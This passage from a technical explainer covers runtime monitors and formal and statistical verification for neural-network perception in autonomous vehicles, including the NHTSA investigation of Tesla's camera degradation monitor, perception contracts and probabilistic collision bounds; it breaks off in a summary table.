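A vehicle could check the premise of the robust-loss lemma exactly by comparing each new scan's features with those of every training scan for which the lemma holds. But real scans are almost never similar enough to satisfy the premise, so this monitor would almost always raise an alarm. Practical monitors store a much coarser summary of the training data.

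#### Recorded activation patterns

One such summary records only which neurons are active. The monitor works in four steps:

1. Choose a layer close to the network's output and a threshold for its neurons, often zero.
2. For every training image, write a 1 for each neuron above the threshold and a 0 for each of the others.
3. Store all the resulting patterns.
4. While driving, compute the pattern of each new image and raise an alarm if it differs from every stored pattern in more than κ places.

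Suppose the layer has four neurons and the stored patterns are 1010, 1011 and 0010. A new image with the pattern 0110 triggers an alarm if κ is 0 but not if κ is 1, because the pattern differs from 0010 in only one place. A data structure called a binary decision diagram makes the comparison fast, with a running time proportional to the number of neurons.

False alarms are common because the training data covers only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. Forty neurons have about 1.1 trillion patterns, while KITTI's 7,481 training scans can supply at most 7,481. Accepting patterns that differ from these in up to two neurons raises the total to at most 6.1 million. Real images produce only a small share of the possible patterns, but a harmless new image can easily produce one that is missing from the list.

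A simpler monitor stores each neuron's smallest and largest values from training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. It has fewer false alarms, but it does not check how neurons vary together. If two neurons both ranged from 0 to 1 in training but always had similar values, the monitor still accepts an image that gives 0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other.

#### A proof about false alarms

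*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a test on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints from camera images and tiny changes in lighting during the day could trigger false alarms. Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for driving. At ten images a second, that rate means an average of one false alarm every ten seconds.

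The solution uses bound propagation, as in the robust loss, to calculate for each training image the range of values each monitored neuron can take when the features at an earlier layer vary by up to ξ. If the whole range lies above the threshold, the monitor records a 1, and if it lies below, a 0. If the range crosses the threshold, the monitor accepts either value. For example, with a threshold of zero and ranges of 0.3 to 0.7, −0.1 to 0.2 and −0.6 to −0.4, it stores both 110 and 100.

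Cheng then proves that if this monitor raises an alarm for a new image, every training image differs from it by more than ξ in at least one earlier-layer feature. If some training image were within ξ in all of these features, the new features would lie within the variation that bound propagation covered. Because bound propagation is sound, every monitored neuron would then lie within its computed range, so the new pattern would already be in the list and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

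The lemma rules out false alarms only for images this close to a training image, so a harmless image farther away can still trigger one. It doesn't cover missed alarms, because a very different image can produce a stored pattern by coincidence. The robust monitor accepts every pattern that the ordinary one accepts, and some others, so it can't catch any image that the ordinary one misses. With a large enough ξ, it would never raise an alarm, and the lemma would still be true.

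Cheng proves that an image within ξ of a training image causes no alarm. The region guarantee requires the converse, that an image which causes no alarm is within ξ of a training image, and the proof doesn't support this.

In the laboratory, the robust version reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that is a drop from about one false alarm every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds. Cheng also tested detection with darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, and reports that the detection rate stayed roughly the same, but doesn't give the figures. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they also raised very few warnings.

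### Checking the boxes

Other monitors check only the network's outputs, not its internal state, for implausible results. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that checks for bounding boxes with an abnormal size or location, objects that disappear, and objects whose class suddenly changes.

Engineers can easily build a dictionary of normal positions and sizes by dividing the image into a grid and recording, for each class and grid cell, the smallest and largest labelled box in the training data. The size cap is the simplest such dictionary, with only one entry. While the car is driving, the software looks up each reported box and raises an alarm if its size is outside the recorded range. For example, a pedestrian 20 pixels tall at the bottom edge of the image would trigger an alarm, because real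 pedestrians there are close to the camera and look much larger.

This monitor can't find a missed pedestrian, because there is no box to look up. Any systematic error in the labels, such as boxes that lag behind fast cars, also carries over to the monitor. On a steep hill, pedestrians appear at unusual heights in the image and can cause false alarms even when the detector is right.

#### Consistency over time

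Tracking software can reveal some missed objects. It estimates where a car seen in previous images should appear in the next one, and if the detector reports no box there, the detector has probably missed the car. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a method that combines this check with one between two cameras. The software uses the small difference between the cameras' views to calculate where a car found in the left image should appear in the right one.

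Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If the monitor waits until a car has been missing for five images, at ten images a second, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 7 m before the alarm. A car that the detector has never found has no track, so this monitor can't flag its absence. It may flag the error later, when the detector finds the car at 20 m although it should have been visible at 60 m. Engineers can use such cases to improve the detector, but the warning may come too late to help the vehicle.

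#### Consistency between sensors

A second sensor can supply approximate ground truth. In one method that Rahman and colleagues describe, software finds the edges of the road in lidar points, labels the road surface, and compares those labels with the output of a neural network that processes camera images. The vehicle can thus estimate the network's accuracy while driving, without a human annotator.

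Comparing sensors reveals an error only if they disagree. Two cameras facing a low sun, for instance, can both miss the same car. When the sensors do disagree, the software has to determine which one is wrong. Braking whenever either sensor reports an obstacle is cautious, but the car then brakes for both sensors' false alarms.

#### Predicting the errors

Another group of monitors uses a second network to predict the detector's errors. Engineers run the detector on labelled images, record where it fails, and train the second network to recognise such cases. Rahman and colleagues describe versions that predict missed objects, the detector's average precision over a series of images, or the IoU of each box. On the road, the last version estimates an IoU that the vehicle can't observe, but the enlargement theorem requires the true IoU to be at least q. If the second network predicts 0.9 for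 a box whose IoU is 0.5, the vehicle will enlarge the box too little.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

Machine-learning researchers usually treat the problem as *out-of-distribution detection*. They score how unfamiliar an image is and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a cut-off.

The simplest score uses the network's own confidence. A classifier typically turns its outputs into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises e to the power of each output and divides each result by their sum. One of these probabilities can be very high even when the image shows none of the classes. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. In about 4,000 cases, the network assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to one of the digits.

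ODIN improves on this in two steps. It first divides all outputs by a constant T, the *temperature*, before applying softmax. Suppose a familiar image produces the outputs 12, 2 and 1, and an unfamiliar one 6, 2 and 1. The highest probabilities are 1.00 and 0.98, which are hard to separate. With T = 3 they become 0.94 and 0.69, and a cut-off of 0.8 separates them. ODIN then changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the highest score. This score tends to rise more for familiar images, which widens the gap further.

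The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a combination of neuron values is. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.9, and we measure each value in standard deviations from its mean. The combinations (2, 2) and (2, −2) both look normal if we check each neuron separately. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because the two neurons rarely deviate in opposite directions. A monitor that stores only each neuron's minimum and maximum values can't detect this difference.

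Researchers developed most of these scores for classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image. A street scene with nine ordinary cars and one overturned truck may look familiar as a whole, even though the truck is the object that matters. Choosing a cut-off also requires examples of unfamiliar images, and engineers can't collect examples of everything they haven't thought of.

### Testing exchangeability during operation

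The calibrated miss rate depends on exchangeability, which is a property of a whole series of images. A single foggy image doesn't disprove it, since the calibration set may also contain some fog, but a long run of foggy images is strong evidence against it. A *conformal martingale* continuously tests exchangeability as images arrive. Its value is like the money held by a gambler who bets against exchangeability, and it is unlikely to grow large unless exchangeability fails.

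1. Choose a number that measures how strange an image is and that the vehicle can compute without labels, such as the Mahalanobis distance.
2. For each new image, compute p, the share of all images so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange. If the images are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so p is at most 0.1 with a probability of at most 10%.
3. Start with a capital of 1. Multiply it by 5 if p is at most 0.1, and by 5/9 otherwise. The average factor is then at most 0.1 · 5 + 0.9 · 5/9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to win.
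4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1,000.

If exchangeability holds, the probability that a starting capital of 1 ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the test runs. This follows from Ville's inequality, which limits the probability of ever multiplying the starting capital by a given factor in a fair or unfavourable game. The limit on false alarms therefore requires no further assumption about the distribution of the images.

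If half the images in fog belong to the strangest tenth, each pair of images multiplies the capital by 5 · 5/9 = 2.8 on average over the long run, and 14 images raise it from 1 to about 1,280. Ten images in typical clear weather reduce the capital to about 0.025, so the test would react slowly to fog after a long clear drive. Engineers can restart the test before every drive, but the limit of 1 in 1,000 then applies to each drive separately. A fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day could have up to ten false alarms a day.

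Consecutive video frames are a more serious problem because they are not exchangeable even when the weather doesn't change. Ten frames in a row can all show the same unusual truck, and a test that uses every frame will soon raise an alarm about it. If the test uses only one image a minute, collecting 14 foggy images takes 14 minutes, and the images still come from similar streets. The test is better suited to a whole fleet, where it can use one image from each drive to show that the calibration set is out of date.

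An alarm is evidence that the images have changed, but it doesn't measure the new miss rate. The change may be harmless, for instance when a city replaces its street lamps and the detector works as well as before. The test also uses no labels, so it can't detect a concept shift that leaves the images unchanged, even if that shift is dangerous.

### Outside the ODD, unlike the training data, or wrong

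These monitors look for different problems, and Dario and colleagues separate three: the system is outside its ODD, the input is unlike the training data, or the model makes an error. Any of these can occur without the other two, as the following examples show for a vehicle whose ODD is certain city streets in daylight.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Only outside the ODD | The vehicle crosses the boundary of its permitted area. The next street looks like those in the training data, and the detector finds every car. |
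| Only unlike the training data | A car with a chessboard paint pattern drives past on a permitted street. No training image shows such a car, but the detector finds it. |
| Only an error | The detector misses an ordinary grey car on a permitted street that looks much like the training images. |

Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution as a region inside the ODD to distinguish the three threats, but real datasets can include data from outside the ODD. In their own experiment, which trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, only 64% of the 12,212 available training images met the ODD's limits on position and orientation. They removed the rest before training.

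#### Three monitors for a runway detector

The experiment used one monitor for each problem:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and orientation with fixed limits for a landing approach.
- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, the number of edges and *entropy*, which measures how varied the pixel values are. It rejects images with extreme values.
- The feature monitor compares the network's features for each detected runway with those of correct detections in training.

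The detector was a small version of YOLOv5, tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported an unmatched box, where a match required an IoU of at least 0.7. The first three columns of figures are shares of all images. The last column is the error rate among the images the monitors accept, calculated from the first three.

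| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors catch almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement each other. But they also reject 41% of all images. The errors they catch make up 9.7% of all images, compared with about 8.2% if the same number of images were rejected at random. The ODD and image monitors are hardly better than chance at picking out errors. The feature monitor is the most useful, because it catches about twice as many errors as random rejection would. An ODD monitor can still be worth having, because its task is to enforce the limits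 within which engineers tested the system.

Dario and colleagues then added fog, noise and blur to the images without changing the recorded position of the aircraft. The system's operational design domain (ODD) excludes fog, but the ODD monitor had no weather data, so it couldn't detect the fog.

| Change to the images | Errors without a monitor | Image monitor: errors missed | Image monitor: correct results rejected | Feature monitor: errors missed | Feature monitor: correct results rejected |
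|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Strongest noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

In the strongest fog, the image monitor rejects 95% of images, although the detector is right in 71% of them. This is acceptable if fog is rare and the vehicle can stop safely. In the strongest noise, the feature monitor misses almost all of the detector's errors. It depends on the same network that the noise disturbs. It also examines the features of reported runways, so it probably has little to check when the detector misses a runway. Neither monitor works well for medium frosted blur.

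Dario and colleagues consider the rate of unnecessary rejections too high for safety-critical use. Their results also come from synthetic runway images that each contain exactly one object. A street scene can contain dozens, and if a monitor raises an alarm for one box, the vehicle has to decide whether to treat only that box or the whole image as unreliable.

### A monitor also needs a guarantee

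Suppose engineers prove that a detector stays within its allowed miss rate if condition A holds, and train a monitor to recognise when A fails. They test the monitor on a finite number of failures, so its measured reliability applies only if future failures resemble the tested ones (condition B). A second monitor could check B, but it would also be trained and tested on finite data and need a condition of its own, so adding more learned monitors cannot make the guarantee unconditional.

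The runway experiment shows how much can depend on B. The image monitor missed 4% of the errors in the strongest fog and 85% of those in medium frosted blur. An engineer who tested it only in fog would have greatly overestimated its reliability in other conditions.

A good detector also makes its monitor harder to test. By the 3/n rule, a monitor must catch 300 out of 300 errors to show that it misses at most 1% of them. If the detector misses one car every 93 hours, collecting 300 errors takes 27,900 hours, or more than three years of continuous driving by one vehicle. Engineers can create artificial errors much faster, but then B includes the assumption that real errors resemble the artificial ones.

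Monitoring is still worthwhile if B is easier to justify than A, and engineers have several ways to make it so.

#### Simpler monitors

A monitor can work without learning from data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor stops the robot if this distance is shorter than the braking distance. Engineers can check such a rule line by line, and it doesn't depend on the obstacle resembling anything in a training set.

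The same rule would make a car almost unusable. At 50 km/h, with a stopping distance of 30 m, the car would brake for any vehicle less than 30 m ahead, even one moving at the same speed. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a laser signal alone can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, although the car should react differently to them. A rule with more exceptions would have to rely on the learned detector to identify objects. Simple rules are therefore most useful as a last resort, for example to brake for an obstacle so close that its class no longer matters.

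#### Physical sensors

A vehicle can measure some ODD conditions without a neural network. A satellite receiver can show whether the vehicle has left its permitted area, a clock can show whether it is night, and a rain sensor can measure water on the windscreen. According to Dario and colleagues, monitors that apply fixed rules to such measurements can be verified and certified.

These sensors can fail, and they measure only some of the relevant conditions. A rain sensor can't detect a bank of fog 100 m ahead. The sun can blind a camera on a clear day when every weather sensor indicates good conditions. Even a perfect measurement only establishes that the vehicle is inside its ODD, where the detector can still make errors.

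#### Combining the confidence

Engineers can also calculate the combined risk that the detector and the monitor both fail. Suppose the detector misses a nearby car on at most 1% of drives, and the monitor raises no alarm on at most 10% of the drives with such a miss. Then a miss without an alarm occurs on at most 0.1% of drives, the product of the two rates. This calculation doesn't require the detector and the monitor to fail independently, because the 10% limit applies only to drives on which the detector missed a car. A monitor failure rate measured on other drives could not be used in this way.

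If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90%. For 95% overall, each needs 97.5%, which raises the 3/n rule to 3.7/n. These figures account only for bad luck in the choice of test cases. If the engineers are 80% confident that future errors will resemble the tested ones, the guaranteed 90% falls to 70%. The calculation shows how much doubt remains, but the 80% is still the engineers' judgement.

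### Tesla's monitor for degraded cameras

NHTSA is investigating a learned monitor that warns the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so a human must supervise it and take over when necessary. It detects the road and other vehicles with cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

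NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and shifted its focus to the monitor. In NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the alleged defect is that this monitor, the degradation detection system, fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

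The document estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are affected and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal and another with an injury. NHTSA makes three main allegations:

- In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.
- Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the system either did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late.
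- In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A consistency check over time can detect when the perception system loses a vehicle, but not when it has missed the vehicle from the start, so the choice of monitor depends on which failure it needs to detect. Radar doesn't depend on visible light and could provide an independent check, although it has errors of its own.

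A monitor that recognises every degraded image would have a perfect detection rate, but it would still fail to prevent a crash if its alerts came only one second before impact. At 110 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 46 m before braking, and the vehicle needs another 78 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². An alert about a stationary car therefore has to come about four seconds before the vehicle would reach it.

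#### The updated monitor

Tesla began to develop an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

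Tesla has also said publicly that a change to its cameras' image processing, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA refers to this statement in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the preliminary evaluation. If this is correct, the change removes one cause of the problem, but fog and dust can still block the light from a car before it reaches the camera.

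In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for the size of the datasets used to train and test two versions of the monitor, and for the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for the cut-off that triggers the monitor and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed alarms. These are the figures needed to judge how reliable the monitor was in testing. Applying them to the road would still require condition B, that Tesla's test examples resemble the conditions drivers encounter.

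Other requests concern the problems that false alarms cause. NHTSA asks how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether this led to more missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. A silent yellow alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also be more likely to overlook a correct one.

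The nine crashes are evidence that the monitor can fail, but they don't establish how often it does. They leave out drives on which it worked, and the published documents don't include the number of miles the vehicles drove in glare, fog or dust. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

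An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, driver alerts and measures against false alarms (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still open at that point, and NHTSA had not published a conclusion about the alleged defect.

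## From detection errors to the safety of the vehicle

An automatic brake can't prevent a collision if the detector reports the obstacle too late. How much delay or error a vehicle can tolerate depends on its speed, brakes and control software. Engineers can describe all of these with equations, so they can prove how a given detection error affects the vehicle. They need separate evidence that errors on the road stay within the tolerable range.

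### Splitting the argument

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* divides a system into parts and connects them through a stated assumption. For an autonomous vehicle, the argument usually has this form:

1. If the output of perception satisfies an assumption A, the controller keeps the vehicle safe.
2. The sensors and the neural network satisfy A.
3. The vehicle is therefore safe.

Verification tools can handle step 1, which concerns ordinary software and the mechanics of the vehicle. Step 2 concerns every image the camera may record, and nobody has a mathematical description of those images. Choosing A is a compromise, because a weaker assumption is easier for the network to meet but makes it harder for the controller to work safely.

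#### How many frames a braking car can miss

Suppose a car whose detector processes ten frames a second approaches a stationary vehicle. Let A be the assumption that once the vehicle is within 40 m, the detector never misses it in more than k consecutive frames. The controller brakes at the first detection and keeps braking even if the detector misses the vehicle in later frames. The car needs 0.5 s to process the frame and build up brake pressure, then decelerates at 6 m/s². It should stop at least 2 m short of the vehicle.

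In the worst case, the vehicle comes within range just after a frame, and the detector misses the next k frames. The first detection then comes 0.1 · (k + 1) seconds after the vehicle came within range. With the speed v in metres per second, the car stops in time if

0.1 · (k + 1) · v + 0.5 · v + v²/12 + 2 ≤ 40.

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the last three terms on the left add up to 25.0 m. The car covers the remaining 15.0 m in 1.08 s, which is enough for ten frame intervals, so k can be as high as nine.

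| Speed | Consecutive frames the detector may miss |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 32 |
| 40 km/h | 18 |
| 50 km/h | 9 |
| 60 km/h | 2 |
| 70 km/h | The car can't stop in time even with perfect detection |

This proves step 1 for any detector, regardless of how it works internally. It also shows where a better detector would not help. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car can't stop in time from 50 km/h even if the detector never misses a frame.

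Step 2 needs data on whole approaches rather than single frames, because a detector that misses a vehicle in one frame tends to miss it in the next. If a detector missed 10% of frames independently, it would miss ten in a row on one approach in ten billion. If a detector with the same miss rate instead misses one vehicle in ten in every frame and always finds the others, A fails on one approach in ten. By the 3/n rule, engineers need three million separate approaches without a failure to show that A fails on at most one in a million.

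### Perception contracts

The limit of nine missed frames is a simple *perception contract*, because the rest of the vehicle provably tolerates it. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) develops such contracts for errors in an estimated position. Its main example is an electric vehicle that follows a lane using LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings.

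A fixed limit such as "at most 20 cm" would be too strict in some places and too loose in others. A car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a large error, while a car at the edge that points outwards can tolerate very little. The contract is therefore a set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a true position and an estimate. A pair may belong to the set only if the controller, acting on the estimate, preserves an *invariant*, a condition that implies safety. The theorem has three premises:

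- The mathematical model of the vehicle and road includes everything the real ones can do.
- The controller preserves the invariant when it knows the true position.
- In every situation the vehicle can reach, the true position and the network's estimate form a permitted pair.

The proof is by induction over time steps. If the invariant holds at one step and the pair is permitted, the controller's action ensures that the invariant holds at the next step. It therefore holds for the whole drive.

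Astorga and colleagues state that the third premise "cannot be formally proven", because no formal specification defines which images belong to which position. They instead recommend extensive testing on recorded and artificially generated images.

#### Learning a contract from images

A program constructs the contract from 24,144 simulated images, which show roads with two, four or six lanes by day and at dawn. It divides the possible positions and headings into 40 regions and repeats these steps for each:

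1. Run the network on the images and pair each true position with the network's estimate.
2. Propose a contract, in the form of a decision tree, that permits all the recorded pairs that preserve the invariant.
3. Search for any other pair that the contract permits but that breaks the invariant.
4. If the search finds one, exclude it and propose a new contract.

The first invariant was too strict because it required the car to move closer to the centre of the lane at every step, so a tiny error near the centre could violate it. If a car was slightly to the right of the centre but its estimated position was on the left, it would steer further right. Astorga and colleagues relaxed the invariant to allow such movements near the centre, where they are harmless.

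With the relaxed invariant and a speed between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, the program found a contract for all 40 regions. In ten of them, however, some of LaneNet's estimates broke the invariant. The contracts for those regions exclude these estimates, so they describe what a safe network would do, and LaneNet doesn't meet them.

They then tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. In the regions without unsafe training images, the contracts correctly classified 99.9% of the new estimates as safe or unsafe. In the other regions, the figure was 89% for detailed contracts and 80% for simpler ones that use only the size of the error.

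The proven half also has a gap. The search in step 3 sometimes returned only false counterexamples, because of rounding and approximated functions. The program then accepted the contract as safe, although Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove it is safe.

Testing against a contract can reveal errors that a test drive would not. In one example, the network detected only two lanes of a three-lane road and misidentified the car's lane. At low speed the car stayed within its invariant, so a check of the vehicle's behaviour would have missed the error. The same error would have broken the invariant at a higher speed, so it violated the contract. Engineers can test against the contract only on roads or in simulators where they can measure the car's true position.

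### Deriving the assumption from the controller

A program can also calculate A without using any images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an aircraft that taxis along a centre line. A 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and not turn more than 35° away from it.

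In the coarsest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and it points left, straight ahead or right, so there are nine possible states and nine possible estimates. The program lists every way the controller and the aircraft can respond to these estimates, marks the failures, and works backwards to rule out every estimate that would make a failure unavoidable. The remaining sequences of estimates form the *weakest assumption*. The modelled aircraft is guaranteed to stay safe if and only if the network satisfies this assumption.

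The assumption permits many wrong answers. When the aircraft is on the right and points right, the network may output "right, pointing right", "right, straight ahead" or "centre, pointing right", because the controller turns left in all three cases. A network trained to meet this requirement is less constrained than one that must reproduce every label.

For nine possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has only seven. For 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes only 82 seconds on a laptop.

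#### Enforcing the assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the assumption. They propose a runtime monitor that stops the system when an estimate violates it. Because the aircraft's true position isn't available at runtime, they also calculate a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. A model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft never leaves the taxiway with this monitor, whatever the network outputs.

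This guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft. In the model, the known starting position and the steering commands determine every later position exactly, so the monitor can calculate where the aircraft is without observing the taxiway. A gust of wind that pushes the real aircraft sideways would invalidate the calculation.

Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated that the probability of the monitor stopping the aircraft approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Their model does not cover what happens after the monitor intervenes. A car on a motorway would still have to reach a safe place, and it might need its perception system to do so.

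### Calculating the probability of a collision

An absolute assumption such as "never more than nine missed frames" is false for a detector that occasionally misses ten. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, therefore calculate how likely a collision is. They tested their method in the CARLA simulator on a car that uses the YOLO11 detector to brake for a stationary red Toyota Prius.

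1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into sections, for example 5 m long.
2. Measure how often the detector finds the obstacle in each section, and calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability.
3. Widen each interval, because the probability also changes within a section. A smooth curve fitted to all the data supplies the amount.
4. Let a model checker calculate the lowest and highest collision probabilities that are possible with detection probabilities inside these intervals.

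The measurements came from 500 drives at 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 detection results. Cleaveland and colleagues then tested the braking system in 500 runs, with the car approaching the Prius from 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them (66%). The calculated range contained this result for every section length they tried. An earlier method, which used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals, never produced a range that contained it.

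The high crash rate is partly due to the controller, which brakes only while the detector reports the obstacle. It releases the brakes at every missed frame, whereas the controller in the earlier example keeps braking. Changing the controller might therefore prevent more crashes than improving the detector, and a model of the whole vehicle lets engineers compare the two changes.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the calculated range contains the true probability with a chosen confidence, provided step 3 widens the intervals enough. They say this condition largely held in their experiments and leave its theoretical study to future work. They also assume that the detection probability depends only on the distance. But a vehicle that the detector never recognises has a detection probability of zero in every frame, far outside the intervals measured on a red Prius. The confidence intervals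 are probably too narrow, because their calculation treats the roughly 360 frames of each drive as independent.

### Error bounds that depend on position

Perception errors are often larger in some places than in others, such as near a corner where a small movement changes the lidar scan completely. A single error bound for the whole road has to cover the worst place. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead divide the possible positions into regions and use conformal prediction to calculate a bound for each. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extend the method to regions in several dimensions.

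The bounds have to hold for a whole run, so the calibration uses the largest error that each recorded run produced in a region. If the total probability of failure may be 5%, the method divides it among the regions, for example 1% for one and 4% for another, and the probability that any bound fails is at most their sum. A verification program then calculates the *reachable set*, which contains every position the car can reach while all errors stay within their bounds. If this set doesn't touch a wall, the car avoids the wall with a probability of at least 95%.

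Geng and colleagues applied this to a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a lidar with 21 beams. They used 2,000 runs to choose the regions and calculate the bounds, and another 2,000 for testing. The proven distance from the wall was up to 21.1 cm, compared with at most 20.0 cm for bounds that depend on time instead of position. This is a small improvement, and the calculation took 211 hours for five seconds of driving. In a simpler test with a car that has to climb a hill, the best reachable set was 21% smaller than with time-based bounds, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.

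A 95% guarantee for one corner is weak. A car cornering continuously for an hour would take 720 such corners, and the guarantee would allow it to leave the calculated set in 36 of them. For a limit of one in a million, engineers would again need about a million calibration examples, each of them a whole run. The runs must also come from the same controller, because a new one would take the car to different positions and produce different errors. Engineers would therefore have to recalibrate the perception bounds after changing the steering software, even if the network stayed the same.

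### Checking the assumptions in a new environment

All these bounds apply to the environment in which engineers collected the data. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) also quantify how well the bounds fit a new environment. They first measure how often the perception system makes errors of each size and calculate intervals for the error probabilities, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success among all systems whose error probabilities lie within those intervals.

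For the new environment, the method initially treats all error probabilities as equally plausible, then updates this assumption with new data to get a probability distribution over the possible error rates. The share of this distribution inside the original intervals is the confidence that the old model still applies. The final guarantee therefore combines a confidence with a success rate, for example "with 70% confidence, the system succeeds at least 58% of the time".

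Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can measure only roughly. The confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments, and zero in ten environments with a systematic measurement error. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because even the mildest of the ten errors had reduced the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%. They excluded environments with smaller errors because they couldn't establish whether those environments still fitted the model. Those smaller errors may matter most for a vehicle, since a 50% failure rate would be obvious without a statistical test.

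The reported confidence is also the median over all positions, so the model may fit poorly in up to half of them. The theorem covers a stricter version that uses the worst position. Peper and colleagues prefer the median because positions with little data would otherwise dominate the result, but a rarely visited position can also be dangerous.

### Acting on the worst plausible state

A vehicle can also use a contract to correct its perception while driving. The contract specifies which estimates are possible for each true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) reverse it to find which true states could have produced the current estimate. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of those states were true. If the detector reports a car 30 m ahead, and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 m, the controller drives as if the car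 were 22 m ahead.

They tested this on a simulated cruise control that uses YOLO and LaneNet in different weather conditions. The original system violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them (73%) and increased the time to complete the corrected scenarios by 2.8% on average.

Miao and colleagues prove that the true state is always among the candidates if the network conforms to the contract. But they use another neural network to learn the candidates from data, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where the true state was not among the candidates. The method is also difficult to apply to missed objects. If the detector can miss a car 20 m ahead, an output of "no car" is compatible with a car at 20 m, so a controller that always acted on the riskiest candidate would have to brake on every empty road.

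The six approaches divide the work between proof, statistics and simulation in different ways.

| Method | Proof | Statistics | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astorga and colleagues | The vehicle is safe if every estimate satisfies the contract. | The share of new estimates that the contract classifies correctly | Lane following and a farm robot |
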